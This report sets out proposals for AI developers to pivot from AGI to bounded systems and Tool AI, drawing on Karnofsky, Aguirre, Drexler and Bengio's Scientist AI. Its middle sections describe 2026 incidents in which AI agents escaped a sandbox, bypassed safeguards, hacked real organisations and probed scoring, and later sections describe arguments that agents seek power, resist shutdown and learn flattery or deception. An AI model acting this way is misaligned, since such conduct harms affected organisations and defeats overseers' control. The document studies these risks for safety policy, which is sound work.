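# Pivoting from AGI research to bounded systems, and Tool AI as an alternative

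## What a pivot away from AGI research would be

Under the proposed pivot from AGI research to bounded systems, the companies that build the most capable AI would stop trying to make their systems more capable across many domains at once. They would instead build bounded systems, which have deliberate limits on their subject matter, their freedom to act, or both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, are working towards it, and OpenAI's leaders already write about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans across most cognitive domains.

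Many such systems are called Tool AI. A tool in this sense gives information or a result to a person, who decides what to do with it. The tool does not act on its own to pursue goals. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong, where much of the early debate took place, describes Tool AI as a way to gain some of the benefits of AGI while avoiding the dangers of letting it act autonomously.

### How developers build general models

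A general-purpose model is a single program that handles many kinds of task, from translation to writing software, without separate engineering for each. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, and a long computation called a training run sets them.

A language model's training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up its basic abilities. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring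 behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train models for long jobs, such as repairing a program until its tests pass.

A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, feeds the results back in, and can act on the outputs, for example by running code or sending an email. The model's weights stay the same, so one model can both answer questions in a chat window and operate a computer through a scaffold.

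### Karnofsky's tool and agent

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which was looking for ways to make a superhuman AI safe to release. His second objection, which a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent.

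His definition has two steps, and the first is the same for both kinds of system. The program has a data set D and a parameter P, some quantity that serves as the measure of success. It works out which action A would make P as large as possible:

A* = argmax over A of P(A, D)

Tools and agents differ at the second step. An agent executes A*, while a tool reports, in a form that a person can use, what A* is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well.

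Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The possible actions are routes, and the program scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can print the route, ignore it, or change some settings to get another. A driverless car could run the same calculation, but it would then drive the route itself.

Karnofsky thought this made a tool safer, because neither of its two steps is an instruction to make P large in the world. A faulty tool may misread the question and rank a bad option first, but nothing in its instructions favours tricking the reader. In his account, the tool also takes D as given, and if more data would improve the ranking, its report can recommend collecting them and explain why. He also thought that programmers could nearly always switch between an agent's second step and a tool's. IBM's Watson answered aloud when it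 played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

Critics replied quickly. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that a badly designed summary could be as dangerous as an agent.

The definition fits the software of 2012 better than it fits a language model. Karnofsky had in mind programs with separate, identifiable code for choosing an action and for carrying it out. Any comparison of options in a language model happens inside its weights, which contain no separate "execute" step that someone could delete. His distinction now applies mostly to what happens outside the model. The model's text changes nothing until a person or a scaffold acts on it, so the modern sense of Tool AI depends on who acts and no longer includes the parameter P.

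### Narrow or general, tool or agent

Karnofsky was writing about AGI, though people often overlook this in later debate. He thought an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode, and his two steps don't limit the range of questions the tool can be asked. People now also use "Tool AI" for systems that do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. This usage confuses whether a system is a tool or an agent with how general it is, and the two can vary separately.

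The first is breadth. A narrow system is competent only in a limited domain, and a general one across many. The second is agency. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, while a tool hands its result to someone else. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor: takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a likely shape, which a biologist then uses or discards | A driverless car: plans a route and drives it, and can do little else |
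| **General** | A 2023 chat model: answers on almost any subject, and the user decides what to do with the answer | A 2026 frontier agent: works through long jobs in many fields, taking its own intermediate steps |

AGI developers are working in the bottom right-hand cell. Bounded systems can sit in any of the other three, so two people who both favour a pivot may want quite different things. Each way out of that corner also removes a different hazard. A driverless car can run someone over, but it cannot help to design a pathogen. A chat model with no scaffold cannot do anything in the world by itself, yet it can still explain a dangerous procedure to a person who means to follow it. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre counts a third property, intelligence, beside generality and autonomy.)

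Both axes are matters of degree. A car that keeps its lane while the driver watches is less of an agent than one with no driver. Karnofsky expected movement along this axis, as operators might let a tool collect data with fewer human checks once it was clear that the process worked.

Current systems can be hard to classify as either agents or tools. In October 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a design, an automated evaluator gave it feedback, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the results improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. The model behaves like an agent within this loop, though its actions go no further than the evaluator. But the final output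 is the sort of thing a tool delivers, a circuit design that a physicist can study and decline to build.

There is no sharp line between narrow and general systems either. A protein predictor that also handles drug molecules is somewhat broader than one that doesn't. A model that writes software nominally does one kind of work, but software is used in nearly every other kind. Even human ability is an awkward benchmark for generality, since people are good at the tasks their lives require and very bad at many they have never needed.

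### What stops, what continues and for how long

A pivot is a developer's lasting change of aim from general capability progress to bounded systems. General capability progress means work that makes AI systems more capable across many domains at once, rather than in one chosen domain. An announcement of a pivot would therefore have to make clear which work will end, which will continue, and whether the company intends to resume the work it ends.

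A pivot away from AGI research would mean stopping work aimed at general capability, whichever technique it uses. The most obvious example is pretraining new and larger general models, but reinforcement learning can also improve a model across many fields after pretraining, and a better scaffold can get more out of unchanged weights. A company that ended its large pretraining runs but kept a big team on reinforcement learning and scaffolding would still be making general capability progress, perhaps at a lower rate.

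Work on bounded systems continues, and safety research can too. The definition also allows the developer to keep selling its existing general models, provided it stops making them more capable. This matters commercially because those models bring in the revenue.

A developer that keeps training more capable general models but withholds agency from them is a hard case for the definition. Its products count as bounded because their autonomy is deliberately limited, but their general capability keeps rising, and anyone who obtained the weights could add a scaffold that makes them agents. This is at best half a pivot, although some people consider limiting autonomy the more important half.

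"Lasting" means that the plan sets no date or milestone for resuming general work. The company could still reverse the decision, because it would keep its staff, chips and old weights.

### Pauses, slower progress and other changes of course

A company that pauses its research expects to restart it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which a developer tests a model). In September it paused again after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is quite likely true, and it shows that a pause can set a company back without changing what it is trying to build.

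Some people outside the companies want a much longer halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances in capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. Their agreement would stop and keep much the same things as a pivot, but it would bind every developer at once, whereas one company could decide to pivot by itself. The agreement would also last only until AI development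 could proceed without catastrophic risk.

Slowing down also differs from a pivot, because work on general systems continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

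Anthropic's own measures take the same approach. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may extend it. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses any newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors. The staff transfers serve the next general model, which Anthropic wants to train to a higher standard of safety and security, so they are not the start of a pivot, though they might look like one on their own.

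In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A lab could keep raising general capability until it reached the limit, and the limit itself can rise, so the proposal would regulate the growth in general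 capability that a pivot would end.

Business reporters use "pivot" more loosely. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to focus on coding tools and business customers, which The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* called a "strategic pivot". The company then scrapped its video generator Sora, and with it a planned $1 billion deal with Disney. But OpenAI was still pursuing AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* lists AGI among the research areas the company was now focusing on, and the executive who ran its applications business became "CEO of AGI deployment". Coding would also be an odd focus for a company that wanted bounded systems, because AI companies need coding skill to build their next models.

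A company can also give up the word "AGI" without pivoting. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* recounts that Altman has called it "not a super useful term", Amodei says he has always disliked it, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calls it outdated. OpenAI began talking about an AI capable of autonomous research, which is hardly a more modest goal. The word was never a firm commitment. According to leaked documents that Gizmodo cites, OpenAI had defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. On that definition, a promise not to build "AGI" would mean little, because it would rule out only systems that could make that much money.

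In late 2026 the leading developers are still making their general systems more capable. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, and Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credits the faster pace of Gemini releases partly to AI that helps to improve AI, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for common rules on how fast or how far this progress may go, but neither has offered to switch to bounded systems.

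## The case for building tools instead of AGI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wants developers to give up AGI and build tools. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), published in March 2025 by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposes that governments stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and that the industry put its effort into tools. Aguirre wrote in his own name but describes his views as compatible with FLI's official position.

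On Keep the Future Human's campaign page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the essay in three points: building AGI is suicidal, people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and they could get those benefits without it. A reader who rejected the last point could still agree with Aguirre, but would have to accept giving up much more.

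### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills. This is a stricter standard than matching people across most cognitive work. No single person meets it, and he compares such a system to a large group of leading experts combined.

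He considers systems with only one of the three properties the least worrying. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

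Adding the third property matters so much because each missing property leaves people with some control over the system, and full AGI would remove all three sources of control. A chess program may make moves that nobody can predict, but it will only play chess. A passive system needs somebody to act on its answer, and a weak one is unlikely to outwit its supervisors.

Aguirre then argues that such a system would probably act against human interests. Developers can train a model to behave as if it cares about people, but they have no method for making sure that it does. Whatever its original task, a competent agent also has reasons to seek money and power and to avoid being switched off, because these make almost any goal easier to reach.

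He also doubts that people could supervise it. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. He argues the point more formally using Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of control systems). Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary. He concludes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact".

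That claim is too strong, because Ashby's law limits how precisely a controller can regulate a system, and people often only need to keep the system within bounds. A single brake pedal can stop a lorry however complicated its engine is. But the brake has to work, and an agent with a reason to avoid being stopped might disable it. The argument therefore depends more on what the system would try to do than on Ashby's law. Aguirre himself says that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

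Aguirre argues that a tool that does part of a job makes the worker more productive, whereas AGI could replace the worker outright. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as more of a job is automated, but only up to a point, after which they collapse even as productivity keeps growing. In this model, most of the harm to wages comes from automating the last part of the job, and stopping short of full AGI is meant to leave that part to people.

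The three properties are hard to separate in practice. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of them very far tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be difficult to keep passive. General models used to be tools largely because they weren't reliable enough to work autonomously. A model that gets each step right with probability r completes an n-step task with probability rⁿ, so at 97% per step it completes a 20-step task only about half the time. When models made frequent mistakes, developers therefore lost little by keeping autonomy low. Now that agents can complete long tasks, keeping a system passive means giving up a capability that customers would pay for.

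### The agent incidents of 2026

During a test of cyber ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

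Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. Later that month, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

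These incidents are good evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The targets were real, and the companies had not authorised anyone to enter them. If the same models had only been able to propose a next step to a person, nothing would have happened until that person carried it out. The two companies also had strong reasons to contain their agents, and knew more than most about how to do it.

Autonomy in particular is harder to blame. The models were also general and highly capable, so we cannot tell from the incidents which property mattered most. A narrow agent trained only to break into computers might have done the same. If so, autonomy and high capability would have been enough without generality, the third of Aguirre's properties. The developers had also placed the agents in hacking tests, some of which they had set up wrongly, so better containment is another possible remedy.

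A simulated exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute offers a partial comparison. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Both ran as agents, so autonomy alone cannot explain the difference. Astra's greater capability may explain it, though its training could also have contributed. This fits a case against all agents less well than it fits Aguirre's view that the properties are worse in combination.

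Nor would taking autonomy away stop a criminal from asking a passive model where a piece of software is weak.

### What Aguirre would build

Aguirre uses "Tool AI" to mean any AI under "meaningful human control". This includes more than systems that give answers to a person. His examples extend to competent agents that are narrow and controllable, and a well-regulated driverless car could qualify. In this report's terms, he is proposing bounded systems, of which tools in the strict sense are one kind.

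He wants narrow systems, general systems that stay around human level, and passive "oracles" that answer questions. (Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a model trained to estimate what is true, is one such oracle.) He also suggests combining these approaches. For example, a developer could use half of a fixed training budget to build a general model and the other half to make it very good at a narrow range of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman in its field, with near-human general intelligence for handling unusual cases.

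Another option is to build a large system from several smaller ones. Some components would be AI models and others ordinary software, and they would exchange information in a form that people can follow. None would be close to AGI, though the whole system could be general and capable. Its safety depends a lot on how the parts are connected, since a scaffold that lets them act without approval would turn harmless-looking components into a general agent.

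Aguirre's standard of control requires people to stay closely involved and keep the important decisions. Where a system does act by itself, the standard requires its developer to guarantee limits on what it can do. To Aguirre, a guarantee means giving the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers already do for other safety-critical equipment.

Current AI models come with no such numbers. Aguirre hopes to get them from formal verification, which Tegmark, Bengio, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and others have explored for AI. An engineer states a property precisely, for example that a person can always shut the program down, and then proves mathematically that the program has it. This works today for quite short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects proof-writing AI to extend the method to the software around a model, and perhaps eventually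 to the model itself.

The wrapper is by far the more plausible of the two. An engineer who doesn't understand the model's weights at all might still prove that a scaffold never sends a command without a person's approval. But the proof would not show that the person understood what they were approving, which becomes a serious gap once the model can draw on far more knowledge than its user has.

Aguirre wants the US government to pay for much of this work through an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure systems. It would fund verification, security features in AI chips, the conversion of existing software to verifiably secure forms, and the use of AI in science. He admits that giving up AGI would delay some medical advances, and he expects tools to displace many workers even without AGI.

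### Making AGI expensive and tools cheap

Aguirre proposes liability rules that would give developers a reason to choose tools over AGI. Creating or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The developer would face strict liability, so an injured party would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

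A developer could qualify for a safe harbour, and so return to ordinary, fault-based liability, by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that the system used little computation, or that it comes with strong guarantees of safety and control. The developer would submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) to an agency or an accredited auditor for approval. If it qualified on low computation, it would need only credible estimates.

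This would push developers towards tools by lowering their expected liability. Suppose a system has probability p of causing harm that costs H, and a victim could prove the developer's carelessness with probability q. The developer's expected bill is p × H under strict liability and p × q × H under fault-based liability. Aguirre thinks fault will be hard to trace in AI systems because many companies contribute to them and nobody fully understands how they work, so q is likely to be small. If q were one in ten, a safe harbour that replaced strict liability with fault-based liability would cut the expected bill by 90%.

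Liability gives companies less incentive to prevent the very largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and any damage beyond that adds nothing to its expected costs. Personal liability for executives helps a little. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and sees it as something legislators could introduce quickly while they build a licensing system.

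The licences would come in five tiers, which depend on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Tier in Aguirre's scheme | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
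| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove and other required features |
| RT-4 | Above a cap on computation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

Aguirre describes the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not generality, and GPT-4 as strong in generality but not intelligence or autonomy. Both would be in RT-1. A frontier agent of 2026 would almost certainly be in RT-3, and its developer could avoid the heaviest requirements by making it narrower or passive.

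Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, even if the developer sells it only as a chat model. Most general models would count as autonomous, because a customer can add a scaffold that lets them do this. To make their systems passive, many developers would have to narrow them or find a way to train models that are deliberately bad at planning, which Aguirre calls "myopic" and mentions as one possibility.

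### Three sliding scales and one legal line

The most obvious legal objection is that autonomy, generality and intelligence come in degrees, but a court has to decide whether a particular system falls under the rule. A developer could keep a system just short of "strong" on one scale and claim the lighter treatment. Aguirre grants that sharp lines are difficult to draw here and that no definition of AGI will satisfy everyone.

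He answers that governments should prohibit superintelligence and manage powerful general systems. The prohibition needs a crisp limit, which he bases on the amount of computation. For general systems, he expects grey areas and wants capable institutions to deal with them. Regulators would not need a perfect definition of AGI, because the developer would have to demonstrate that its system qualifies for a safe harbour. He compares this to the law on hazardous materials and to the classes of medical device. Companies, non-profits and government agencies would work out detailed standards over time, and courts could start applying the liability rule before those standards were finished.

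This is a reasonable answer for most systems. The law already uses many concepts that come in degrees, such as carelessness, and putting the burden of proof on developers means that vagueness hurts them rather than the public. But someone still has to approve each safety case, and the hard cases, such as coding models, are also the commercially important ones. The intelligence test may also no longer be useful. Aguirre counted OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024, as already strong in intelligence, so the best models of 2026 would count as strong too, and their tier would depend only on the other two properties.

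Counting properties can also lead regulators to misjudge risk. Aguirre notes that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He is surely right, but regulators would then need a list of dangerous subjects as well as the three scales.

### The Foresight Institute's scenario for 2035

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a scenario in which the world has chosen Tool AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews and several rounds of comment. The 13 contributors included Aguirre, Korinek, and people from Anthropic and DeepMind, though none formally endorsed the result. A companion scenario describes decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the two scenarios as plausible futures for 2035, intended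 as starting points for criticism rather than predictions.

The Tool AI scenario assumes that developers focus on scaling systems that assist people and have limited agency, and that these systems deliver many of the benefits usually expected from AGI. It also assumes that new national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. The forecasting site Metaculus posted questions based on the scenario's key milestones so that people could estimate whether the world was moving in that direction.

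Robot fleets and automated factories fit Aguirre's broad definition of tools, provided the machines are narrow and controllable. But by 2035 so much work has been automated that wages no longer reliably support everyone. The dividends are meant to address this, though the scenario still predicts that poverty will be a problem. One reader of the launch post was more optimistic and thought rising demand for physical work would lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots took those jobs too.

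Petrini and Erkers assumed that society steers towards tools, then worked out how that might go. Their scenario makes the proposal easier to picture, but it can't show that this outcome is likely.

They report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". The same reader pointed out that an outright ban on AI agents got only one of 39 votes in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey was small, its respondents were an unusual group, and the question implied a permanent ban. A member of the Foresight team replied that the interviewees saw Tool AI as a great solution, but "mostly interim".

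### A stage or a destination

Aguirre also wants people to be able to decide later, after they understand AI much better and have had a global discussion, whether to build some form of controllable AGI or even let machines run the world. His main argument is that waiting preserves the choice. If AGI can be made safe, people can still build it later and enjoy most of the benefits, but a fatal mistake made in haste cannot be undone.

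Getting only "most of the benefits" would still be a real loss for people who die of a curable disease in the meantime. The choice also stays open only if nobody else builds AGI first, so Aguirre wants governments, including those of the United States and China, to bind every developer rather than rely on one company's restraint.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released in October 2025, sets a similar condition. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. They include Stuart Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, retired admiral Mike Mullen, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

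The variety of signatories shows that the worry crosses political lines, but signing doesn't commit anyone to Aguirre's whole programme. The statement welcomes AI tools and covers only superintelligence, so someone could sign it and still want companies to build AGI that roughly matches human experts. Aguirre would object that such AGI would soon be used to design something better, so a ban on superintelligence alone may come too late.

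Most of these advocates treat building tools as a stage before AGI, though one without an end date. Whether it is also a stage before superintelligence is less clear. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, and if he is right, the scientific consensus that the signatories ask for may never arrive. He holds out some hope for an intelligence carefully built by entirely different methods, with provable safety properties. Until such methods exist, a developer that accepted his argument could not say when it expected to resume general work.

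## The case for general intelligence without agency

Yoshua Bengio thinks an AI can keep its breadth and become more capable than any human expert, so long as nobody trains it to pursue goals. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build such a system, says in *Research* that agency rests on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. A developer that followed this plan would move from general agents to general tools, and would give up much less than one that built AI only for proteins or weather.

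### Oracles and services

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an early version of the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, but an answer can still persuade its reader to do something harmful. Bengio's group describes this older work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that somebody has already built. Such an oracle may have preferences before anyone asks it a question, and the box only restricts how it can act on them.

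In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that people need to put so much capability into one system. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, developers build many systems that each perform some task, such as translating text. The range of tasks grows until the services together cover almost everything. One service develops new services, so the collection can handle an unfamiliar problem as a general intelligence would. Some services may be agents, but progress doesn't depend on them.

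Drexler expects AI research to speed up as specialised tools automate more of it, while people guide and monitor the work from outside the research loop. He also addresses the fear that an AI adviser would manipulate its client. If developers optimise advice for its results, they reward manipulation, because the results depend on whether the client follows the advice. They can instead optimise the accuracy of the system's estimate of what would happen if the client took a given action, and leave the choice to the client. Much of Bengio's design develops this point.

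Drexler warns that the services in his model could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he wants more study of when a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent. The leading companies have since trained single general models instead, and then taught those models to act. Drexler's plan also would not be a pivot away from AGI research, because a developer following it would keep advancing general capabilities, driven by automated AI research.

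### Bengio's account of why agents misbehave

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into real organisations that summer, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He offers hypotheses, most of them about training.

He begins with pretraining. People with goals wrote the text that a language model learns to imitate, so its patterns reflect those goals. Staying alive and controlling one's circumstances are common themes in human writing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, cites a finding by Anthropic that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way.

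Reinforcement learning then adds goals more directly. Developers reward models for correctly answering problems that a program can check, for completing tasks using software tools or working with people, and for giving answers that human raters approve of. After training, a model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio calls this goal-seeking, and stresses that he is describing a mechanism, not claiming that the model is conscious. The goals are often vague. If a rater prefers flattery to an unwelcome truth, or fails to notice a deception, training reinforces the flattery or deception.

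Like Aguirre, Bengio expects a capable goal-seeking system to try to keep itself running and gain control. Larger models that are trained for longer are better at searching for ways to reach their goals. Agents with overlapping goals can also benefit from communicating. Bengio concludes that such behaviour could get worse as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

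This fits METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fairly well, because an interest in how a test is scored is roughly what one would expect from systems rewarded for high scores. But we can't tell from the incident how much imitation contributed and how much reinforcement learning did. Bengio would change both, so his alternative uses a different kind of training data and a different training target.

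### "Someone claimed x" and "x is true"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes this alternative, Scientist AI, and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that a statement y is true given some context x. A language model instead estimates the probability of which words come next, so it can assign a high probability to a false sentence because people often write it.

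A process called contextualization turns each source in the Predictor's training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with when and where. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data set records that the society said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", can also be recorded as a communication act.

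A model trained only to predict such records might learn no more than what people tend to say. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed x, the design therefore requires training to include "x is true" as a possible part of the explanation. The truth of x is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that is not directly observed but helps explain the observations. For example, a single fact about a chemical can explain reports from many laboratories in many languages. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn such facts because they explain the data more compactly than a separate habit of speech for each author would.

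A user could then ask how likely it is that a drug works and how likely its manufacturer is to say it works, and get two different numbers. Whether this distinction would hold in fields with few direct measurements, such as politics, is an open empirical question. A proposed test uses paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements to check that the Predictor's probabilities stay consistent.

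Contextualization has no finished algorithm. The paper lists requirements for it but doesn't provide a program that could sort a large part of the internet. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a direct measurement, which is hard because one reader may see a table of trial results as a measurement while another sees it as a drug company's claim. The design cautiously treats most ordinary sources as claims, which leaves fewer firm facts to learn from.

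### The Bayesian posterior and the Explainer

Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating a starting belief on all the evidence. The starting belief, or prior, is P₀. It spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. With a data set Dₙ of n records, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

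Suppose a new drug has a 20% prior probability of working. Its manufacturer claims that it works, which it would do with probability 95% if the drug worked and 60% if it didn't. The claim raises the probability only to about 28%. An independent trial then gives a positive result, which has an 80% chance if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. This raises the probability to about 86%. The manufacturer's claim is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it even if the drug didn't work.

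Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the prior and the data determine every answer, regardless of what the user wants to hear or what effects the answer might have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Computing the posterior exactly over so many statements is impossible in practice, so the Predictor approximates it by minimising an objective J(Q), which must be zero when Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. As with contextualization, Bengio and colleagues specify the required properties and leave the choice of a practical objective open.

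The Predictor can answer directly, much as a person makes a quick guess. For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements relevant to the query. The Predictor, rather than the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. During training, the Predictor also learns in this way about facts that never appear as observations. The user can receive the statements along with the final probability and see what the answer depends on.

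### Training that ignores consequences

A system whose only goal is accuracy might still have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose, and then lose on purpose. If developers rewarded an AI whenever its published forecasts came true, they would give it the same incentive.

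The design therefore requires consequence-invariant training, in which the Predictor learns from a fixed data set and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out releasing several saved versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best, because that version may have made its forecasts come true. The Predictor can still estimate the consequences of an answer when someone asks about them.

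Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. Take two futures that share the same past and that the prior considers equally likely, for example because they differ only in how a coin lands. Let σ be the operation that swaps them everywhere, including in the Predictor's queries. The objective must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

An objective that favoured Predictors for making the coin land heads would fail this test, because the swap would make it favour tails instead. The training updates must be symmetric in the same way, but the Predictor itself does not have to be, since an imperfect network will make lopsided errors.

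The symmetry doesn't exclude every kind of steering. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence each step. A Predictor with the required symmetry could not pull the point towards, say, +5 from both sides, but it could pull the point towards zero, because zero stays in place when left and right are swapped. The paper also concedes that the formal requirement is strong and hard to check from the outside.

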